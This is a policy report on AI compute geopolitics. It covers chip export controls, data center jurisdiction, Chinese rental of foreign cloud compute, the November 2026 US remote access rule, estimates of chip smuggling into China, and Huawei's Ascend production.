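Goods withheld from one buyer also go to others. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, more than twice the number needed for the batch in the table, before new American controls closed that market. In the following quarter, the four big American chip designers' share of the world's HBM jumped. Epoch AI attributes the jump to both the loss of Chinese customers and rapid growth in American demand.

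### Stock and flow

Chips keep working for years after delivery, so computing capacity is the total stock of chips in use, and each delivery adds to it. A supplier country that stops selling chips cuts off new deliveries but doesn't reduce the buyer's existing stock. How much this hurts the buyer depends on how fast everyone else's stock is growing.

Deliveries of new compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. They grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is weak and could reflect a lull before Nvidia begins to report Rubin sales.

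If deliveries grow 2.5-fold each year and the latest year's deliveries equal 1, the year before contributed 1/2.5, or 0.4, the year before that 0.16, and so on. All the earlier years add up to 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67, so the latest year makes up 60% of the total of 1.67.

Over that latest year, the world's stock grew 2.5-fold. A country that received none of the new chips has therefore fallen to 40% of its former share. If it began with 10% of the world's compute, it has 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. For any steady growth factor g, the share falls to 1/g of its previous level each year:

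| Yearly growth | Latest year's part of the stock | Share left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's older estimate of average growth in total compute since 2022. That rate also fits the largest individual sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for the most compute in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. A country without new chips would fall behind the biggest sites faster than it would fall behind the world as a whole.

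The calculation leaves out the retirement of old chips. This makes almost no difference to the world total, because at 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than five years old are only 1% of all deliveries. It matters a great deal to a country under a ban, because its chips all age together. Faults are a problem from the start. Patel says operators have to remove around 15% of Blackwell chips after installing them, and some of these go back to the manufacturer. A supplier that refused to sell new chips would probably also refuse to replace faulty ones.

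It also leaves out software improvements that get more out of old hardware. Patel notes that an H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than it could with the much weaker GPT-4, so he considers the chip more valuable in 2026 than it was three years earlier. A banned country could therefore do more each year with the chips it has, even as its share of the total fell.

Newer chips have improved more at some kinds of work than their rated operations per second suggest, so a country that cannot buy them falls further behind in that work. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while total compute grew 2.6-fold. A country that received no new chips that year would have kept about 22% of its former share of agentic inference capacity, compared with 38% of its share of total compute.

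All these figures apply to a complete cutoff. A country that makes some chips itself, smuggles chips in or rents them abroad would fall behind more slowly.

### Electricity as a rival limit

The second premise may not hold when electricity is the limit, because a chip supplier does not control the power supply. Power was the limit for many American companies in 2024 and 2025. CNAS calls it the most common constraint of those years, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. In January 2026, however, Wei said that his wafers were the bottleneck. In February Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the problem "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March another OpenAI executive said the shortage was specifically in memory. Companies can face different limits in the same month, depending on which contracts for chips, buildings and power they have already signed.

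A shortage of power can also cause a later shortage of chips. A company that expects to wait for a grid connection orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. When the power arrives, chipmakers have not built the factories needed to meet demand.

Patel thinks chips will remain a harder problem than power or data centers because they take longer to supply and have fewer substitutes. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center takes less than one, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Data center owners who can't get a grid connection can generate their own power with gas turbines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries, or ship engines, which one company is using at a site in New Jersey. They can also afford to pay more for power, since Patel estimates that doubling its price would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour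 to about $1.50.

This forecast could prove too optimistic. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and admits that the regulatory changes needed to free up spare grid capacity will not be easy. If chipmakers ever produced 200 gigawatts of chips in a year, electricity could easily become the tighter limit again.

Chips are also the tighter limit partly because American companies can build data centers abroad. CNAS notes that executives who complain about chips are already counting on sites in allied countries. Without those sites, a shortage of data centers with power might again limit the companies, and a larger supply of chips would add less computing capacity.

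China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The power surplus helps in some ways, letting China connect new data centers to the grid without a long wait and keep old, inefficient chips running after other owners would have replaced them.

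It can also offset the higher electricity use of Chinese chips. In Epoch AI's data, Huawei's main AI chip in early 2024, the Ascend 910B, is rated at about 0.35 H100-equivalents and 400 watts, so it needs around 60% more electricity than an H100 for the same rated work. For the stronger Ascend 910C, the difference is about 30%.

To match the 480,000 H100s in the table, Huawei would need almost 1.4 million Ascend 910Bs, which would draw about 540 megawatts instead of 336. China could supply the extra 200 megawatts without much trouble, but getting enough chips would be much harder. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that Huawei sold 100,000 of these chips a quarter in early 2024. At that rate, supplying almost 1.4 million would have taken more than three years.

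## Who hosts, owns and may use the computing capacity

The third premise is that compute determines who can offer and use cloud services. This is hard to test because the chips in large data centers are rarely hosted, owned and used within a single country. A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to a Malaysian company, remain subject to American export law and train a model for a developer in China.

One company can own computing capacity that another uses, even when both are in the same country. Epoch AI's database of AI clusters lists Oracle as the owner of a large cluster planned for Abilene, Texas. The database quotes an arrangement from early 2025 under which Oracle would take the cluster on a lease and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. OpenAI would run its models there, but either Oracle or Microsoft could cut off its access.

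Governments start to care about such arrangements when the parties come from different countries. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 plans to build a 5-gigawatt campus and operate it with several American companies. The United Arab Emirates will have authority over the site because it is on Emirati territory. The United States will have a claim to authority over the American operators, and its export rules already cover the chips. Contracts will determine who can use the compute, within any limits the two governments set.

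### Three estimates of the American share

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and production data since 2022 | AI compute, by the country where it ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| AI clusters, May 2025 | Known large clusters, by the country where they stand | About 75% | 15% |
| Chip ownership, end of 2025 | Chips belonging to five American companies, anywhere in the world | 71% | Not counted |

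All three estimates come from Epoch AI, but each counts something different, so their agreement is partly coincidental. *Geopolitics of AI* gives the customs-based shares, which include chips China makes itself. Customs records track declared goods, so a server smuggled from one country to another can still be counted in the first.

The cluster database covers only large installations that its researchers know about. It can miss chips scattered across ordinary cloud data centers, as well as clusters that a company or government does not disclose. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in traditional supercomputing but have only marginal shares of AI cluster performance.

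Timing may explain part of the gap between the two figures for China. The world's AI compute has more than doubled since May 2025, so China could have added many chips and still lost a third of its share. But the two estimates also differ in coverage, so comparing them doesn't prove that China's share fell.

The ownership figure covers the five American hyperscalers, whose combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each chip to its owner regardless of location, so chips in an Amazon data center in Frankfurt count as Amazon's. American companies as a group own more than 71%, because the figure excludes other American owners such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. Some of those chips are abroad, since American hyperscalers often build data centers in other countries.

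This concentration supports the part of the third premise about who can offer cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies overall, and Epoch AI considers them almost certainly the three largest for AI as well. But chip ownership is an imperfect guide to who offers cloud services. Meta owns a great many chips and has no cloud business. Microsoft rents to its customers some compute that it rents from neoclouds, which are smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

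None of these estimates covers use. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 chips in Virginia, all three count them as American.

### Whose law follows the operator

A government can usually claim authority over whatever happens on its territory. International law also lets it claim authority over its nationals abroad, including companies. Amazon's data centers in Germany are therefore subject to German law, and they can also be subject to American law because Amazon is an American company.

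Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far the second kind of authority reaches. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries by putting one standard question to an AI search tool, then checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. For each project they looked for the operator, meaning a company that ran the facility or provided cloud services from it. Companies that supplied only money or hardware did not count.

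Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

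American companies run relatively few of the projects, but those they run are large. To estimate total American reach, Richardson and colleagues started from an industry figure that puts 54% of the world's data center capacity inside the United States. They then added the American-operated share of the rest:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

With the figure for AI projects in place of 48%, the result is 80%.

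Both inputs are uncertain. More than a third of the investment has no known operator. If American companies ran about 75% of that portion, as they do where the operator is known, the total would rise from 76% to 89%. The sample also has little data on China, where public information is scarce. Chinese operators account for only 5% of the investment in the sample, although the customs-based estimate implies that China has more than a third of all AI compute outside the United States.

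A rough correction is to start from the 72% of AI compute in the United States, assume that American companies operate none of China's 10%, and apply the 56% to the remaining 18%. That gives 82%, so "about four-fifths" is a reasonable estimate despite the weak data.

The United States could assert a legal claim over four-fifths of the computing capacity, but that does not guarantee compliance. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim the same data center, and that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing treaties. They expect Washington to have to negotiate with host countries, as it has over the CLOUD Act, a law that can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad.

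By value, the only operators the researchers could identify were American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable operator from either country. Yet every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs. To influence a project without an American operator, Washington would have to rely on export controls or diplomacy.

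### Compute North and Compute South

Countries also differ in the kind of compute they host. In a 2024 census, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which countries had regions where large public cloud companies offered AI chips, and whether those chips were suitable for training models or mainly for running them. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, summarizes the three resulting groups. Countries in the "Compute North" host enough infrastructure to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mostly just deploy it, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful AI compute. A small number of countries host most of the advanced capacity.

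The census covers only what public clouds offer to customers, so it leaves out private clusters such as Meta's. It also assigns compute to the country where it is located, so a country can belong to the Compute North because an American company keeps advanced chips there, and drop out if the company moves them abroad.

The categories are still useful for the third premise because training and inference have different location requirements. A developer can train a model on another continent and bring back the finished parameters. A hospital that uses a model all day needs a service that stays available, and may have to keep patients' data inside the country. A modest data center at home could be more useful to the hospital than a share in a huge one abroad.

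### What a data center on home soil secures

India's data center policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan both present domestic data centers as a way to protect national interests or sovereignty. Hosting them lets a government inspect the buildings, tax them, apply its own privacy law and, in an emergency, take possession of the chips. The government can also forbid the operator to obey a foreign order, although the operator may then face penalties in its home country.

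How much protection this gives depends on which other parts are foreign. The delays in this table are rough judgments, and contracts could change them.

| Foreign part | What a foreign government could order | When the host country would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No new chips or replacements | Over months and years, as the stock ages |
| Software | No more licenses, updates or support | Within weeks or months |
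| Operator | Closed accounts, or disclosure of data | Within hours or days |

A locally owned data center full of Nvidia chips is exposed mainly to a ban on new chips, which takes effect slowly. If Microsoft runs the data center, the host country depends on Microsoft's decisions every day, and holding the building could do little to replace the staff and software that make it work.

A government that excludes American companies in favor of local operators may end up with a smaller or later data center, because the American companies have the chips, the customers and the experience. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, in 12% of all projects and in a quarter or more of those in Malaysia, France and the Netherlands. The usual causes were local politics and regulation, or shortages of money, energy, talent or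 chips. The researchers suggest that some countries would do better to accept foreign operators and negotiate the terms.

### How a provider can refuse service

A cloud customer uses chips through an account, which the provider can suspend. The provider can also reject the customer's payments, block connections from a country, or decline to renew a contract, though declining to renew is slower and attracts less attention. A customer that has kept copies of its data and models elsewhere can move to another provider with spare capacity, but many providers had none in 2026.

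Cutting off cloud service takes effect much faster than refusing to sell chips. A country that receives no new chips falls behind over months and years, but a customer whose provider closes its account loses the computing capacity it rented the same day. The provider can restore service just as quickly, so cloud access would be useful for bargaining if a government could direct the provider.

Two disputes in 2025 made this a political issue, although neither involved AI chips. In July, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a stake of about 49%. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft apparently acted to comply with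 European law, so governments other than a provider's own can also prompt a cutoff.

The other dispute concerned the International Criminal Court. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, but denied suspending service to the court as a whole. Nobody disputes that Khan was disconnected, but it is less clear whether Microsoft or the court made the decision. Accounts of Microsoft shutting down the court's email are overstated.

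European institutions and their suppliers have responded. Microsoft promised in April 2025, before the dispute became public, to sue over any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. In October, the court confirmed plans to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed by a German state-owned company. The same month, the European Commission published criteria for scoring cloud services on their exposure to foreign owners, laws and supply chains.

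These steps help most with email, documents and ordinary data storage, for which Europe has its own suppliers. A European AI cloud could protect its customers from an order to an American operator, but it would still have to buy AI chips that are under US jurisdiction.

### How Chinese companies rented what they could not buy

For years, American law treated shipping a chip differently from using one over a network. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The restrictions that began in 2022 applied to the chips themselves.

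Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send AI chips to a Chinese company's sites outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated this requirement. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips for a data center of its own in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such rentals, as TechSpot explains, but the Trump administration abandoned it before it took full effect.

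Alibaba and ByteDance increasingly trained their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, according to Financial Times reporting that Tom's Hardware summarizes. They leased compute from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Operators in Singapore said demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington tightened restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China.

TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a deal with the Malaysian cloud operator Aolani that would give ByteDance access to about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 500 racks. SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in Malaysia, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. That total includes capacity for customers from every country, so it shows how much was available for Chinese companies to rent, not how much they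 rented.

The total amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is unknown. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. She projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, so renting about 3% of American compute would be enough for a 60% increase. This is a scenario rather than a measurement, but it shows how Chinese developers could benefit greatly from a market too small to matter much to American cloud companies.

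Rental also exposed a weakness in the third premise. Chinese companies owned few advanced chips but still used them on a large scale, because they could rent them from providers in other countries that wanted customers. Only companies with compute could offer the service, but who could use it depended on contracts and on the law, which Washington could change.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

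The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Legally, it is a license requirement for moving the chips, though news reports often describe it as a ban on renting chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier anywhere in the world needs a license to export or transfer AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed group includes China and Hong Kong. The rule also applies if a company's parent is headquartered in one of these places, so it covers ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore.

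"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. They would draw about 0.5 megawatts, or 1.3 megawatts with the rest of the data center, and rent for around $16 million a year at $2.40 an hour each.

That threshold is low by the standards of AI developers. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so five of the 72-chip racks in ByteDance's Malaysian deal would exceed it, and the whole cluster would exceed it more than a hundred times over.

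An operator cannot necessarily avoid the rule by spreading chips across several sites, because the limit also applies to "linked data centers," which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. If an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites, each site is below the threshold, but the total of 1,000 is above it if the sites are linked. Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers in this way, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers.

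The rule still applies after chips are delivered. If a data center in Indonesia buys chips for local customers and later reassigns them to a Chinese customer, the change of use can require a license, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

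Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." The US government can deny their owners more chips, although it cannot switch off those already installed in a place like Johor. The same kind of pressure worked on TSMC in 2020, and it should work on most cloud operators, because an operator that stops buying chips soon falls behind its competitors. The threat is weaker against an operator that does not plan to expand.

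Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees, are exempt. The exemption could matter a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems for large numbers of users outside China. It may also be hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can often train a language model too, and an operator would have to monitor its customers' work to know which they were doing.

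### Five countries with a new license requirement

A separate part of the rule applies even when no Chinese customer is involved. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

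A Malaysian cloud company that wants chips to serve Malaysian banks has to wait for a license, while an American competitor can import the same chips and report them afterward. If licenses are slow or rare, American companies will end up operating more of the compute in these five countries. The US government would then have influence over that compute through its operators as well as its chips. Hosting a data center would give Malaysia or Brazil less control over computing capacity than before.

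The Commerce Department also says in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and further license requirements among the possible penalties.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS (2026) gives the brief justification that Chinese companies should not be able to get around the restrictions on shipping chips by using the same chips in a third country. The logic is hard to fault, because the restrictions are meant to limit what Chinese developers can do with advanced chips, and a model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Beijing.

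A counterargument is that renting chips to Chinese companies is safer for the United States than exporting them. A provider can watch for suspicious use and close an account, whereas an exported chip cannot be taken back. Renting also keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and gives them less reason to buy from Huawei. The argument is more persuasive for inference, which requires continuous access, than for training, because a developer can download a finished model in minutes and closing the account after that achieves little.

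The lawyers object to how the government made the change. The rule contains statements about the legal status of earlier data center deployments for Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements significant but contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now find that the government considers some of their past business unlawful. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position without fully overturning it, which leaves companies to work out which parts of that position still apply.

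BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. This does not make the rule invalid, but the officials who must interpret it and issue the licenses did not draft it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and comments are likely to challenge the threshold and the definition of linked data centers.

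A more serious gap may be in the United States itself, because the license requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad and so appears not to cover chips that an American company buys and installs domestically. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent directly from American ones. It favored the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would redefine "export" to include remote access and so let BIS regulate remote access to both foreign and American data centers. Cloud companies would then have to verify who their customers are and who ultimately uses the compute. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

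### The first weeks

Some suppliers have already gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese companies. The rule would allow a data center to rent out about 760 H100s without a license. But a seller cannot easily check how many chips a neocloud's customers are using, and because chips are so scarce, it can sell to someone else.

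*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis's article on the rule, reports that the supply chain and the capital markets are pulling back from anything related to China. According to a summary of the article on the news site AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026), SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The summary also states that Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have put related loans on hold.

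The sum is less than 2% of what the four biggest American technology companies expect to invest in 2026, and some of the business may return once licenses are granted. The loss is much larger for the region's smaller operators, which borrowed money to build for Chinese tenants. If a bank stops lending, a project can end before officials rule on a license.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep inference abroad. The rule gives them a reason to do this. A large training run needs thousands of connected chips, which the rule covers through its threshold and its definition of linked data centers. Inference can run on small, separate groups of chips below the limit, if suppliers are still willing to rent to Chinese customers. But training in China requires chips that Chinese companies went abroad to find.

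## How far a restricted country can replace what it is refused

A common objection is that a country cut off from AI chips will get them some other way. China has had years and plenty of money to try. Besides renting chips abroad, its companies can buy smuggled ones, import those the United States still permits, or use chips China makes itself.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch is 90% confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025, but those were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s.

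Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated how many leave legitimate supply chains and, separately, how many are sold inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip passes through the first point and nearly every one through the second.

The diversion estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusts this figure down because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then up to allow for undetected smuggling. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

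The resale estimate is based on the number of sellers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and got a median of 700,000 chips.

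The combined figure is a weighted average that favors the diversion estimate, because indictments give specific quantities. It is still closer to the resale estimate because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging such distributions pushes the median up.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that most of the $2.5 billion worth did. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s.

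The Megaspeed case was still unresolved in November 2026. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips had left the country and denied having cleared Megaspeed. The prime minister said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia. Singapore, which investigated several companies in 2025, said it had received little information or help from the United States. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China, in which case the alleged total would fall by about two-fifths.

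### How much smuggling goes undetected

The detection rate is the weakest assumption in the diversion estimate because chip smuggling has no detection record of its own. Epoch AI's median estimate is that journalists and investigators have found about 25% of all diversion. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. Epoch AI drew on evidence about tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals.

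If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion really reached China, a detection rate of 80% would put total smuggling at less than 190,000. A rate of 25% would put it at 600,000, and a rate of 10% at 1.5 million. Epoch AI's 90% range for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could account for most of that range.

Other estimates come from Grunewald and Fist of CNAS, who covered 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which extended their work to 2025. The table gives the medians in H100-equivalents.

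| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | Built on CNAS | 159,000 |
| 2025 | Not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | Not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range for the total | Not covered | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are closer in chips than in compute because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more of the newer models, including many from the Blackwell generation in 2025. The ranges overlap heavily, but this is weak confirmation because two of the estimates draw on the third, from CNAS. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and typical sales per seller. If CNAS misjudged the market, the other two are probably wrong in the same direction.

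Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, which may be why the goods appear in Chinese records.

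The mismatch does not prove smuggling. Two countries' trade figures often disagree because the countries value goods differently or shipments pass through a third port, and not every server contains restricted chips. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

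C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit trade, also found diverted chips in trade records. Its researchers searched only six months of government records and think their count almost certainly understates the real volume. Seizures have been far smaller. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). About 260 shipments of that size would fill the gap in the trade data.

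Epoch AI describes its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. If both fractions are right, China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, close to 10% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025. That agrees with the share of about 10% that Epoch AI derived from customs and production data. China's share would be about 7% under the low smuggling estimate and 14% under the high one, in which case smuggled chips would make up most of the country's compute.

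### The H200s that did not arrive

In early 2026, China's legal chip imports seemed likely to overtake smuggling. The United States had agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same rated performance as the H100 and more memory. One forecast at the time was that H200s would provide about 60% of the compute China acquired that year, and Huawei's chips about 25%.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, considered a scenario in which China received three million H200s in 2026. That would have more than doubled the country's compute in a year. The brief estimates that China could not produce as much compute itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

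Nvidia had licenses and orders for H200s but had not shipped any to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. Nvidia left Chinese data centers out of its revenue outlook.

The forecasters correctly predicted that Washington would permit the sales, but they wrongly assumed Beijing would let the chips in. With few or no legal imports, China has had to rely more on Huawei.

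### Foreign parts in Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, but many contain foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. TSMC had officially made such chips for another Chinese company, Sophgo. According to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it followed the rules.

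The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two logic dies, so the TSMC dies were enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs, before any packaging losses.

Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung, before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. A teardown of a 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory. Huawei's output of about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could produce without foreign parts.

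In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that production would fall in 2026 because the foreign memory would run out. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and they expected Huawei's total to stay below one million.

They were about right on Chinese HBM but too low on the total. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will supply about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, out of 1.5 million:

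| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei got around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by designing a chip, the 950PR, that does not need it. This works because a language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second.

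Slower memory probably can't completely replace HBM for leading language models, but it could be useful for part of the work. Patel and colleagues underestimated this usefulness when they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for these models.

The mix in the table is uncertain, especially the amount of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI infers from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. If the figures are about right, chips with foreign HBM account for roughly two-fifths of Huawei's rated compute in 2026. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year.

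### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei's 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also more powerful, averaging about 3.9 H100-equivalents each, compared with about 0.6 for Huawei's. In total, Huawei's chips will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the figure would be 6%.

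By this measure the Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, down from 0.76 for the older 910C, mainly because Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400. SMIC, which now makes most of these dies, has more trouble with large dies than TSMC does. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of SMIC's small phone dies work. With the same density of defects, about 18% of the old Ascend dies would work, compared with about 35% of the new ones.

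The comparison is a little unfair to the 950, which can process 8-bit numbers directly. The 910C can't, so Epoch AI rated it on 16-bit work. But Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so developers usually get less of the rated performance out of an Ascend than out of an Nvidia chip.

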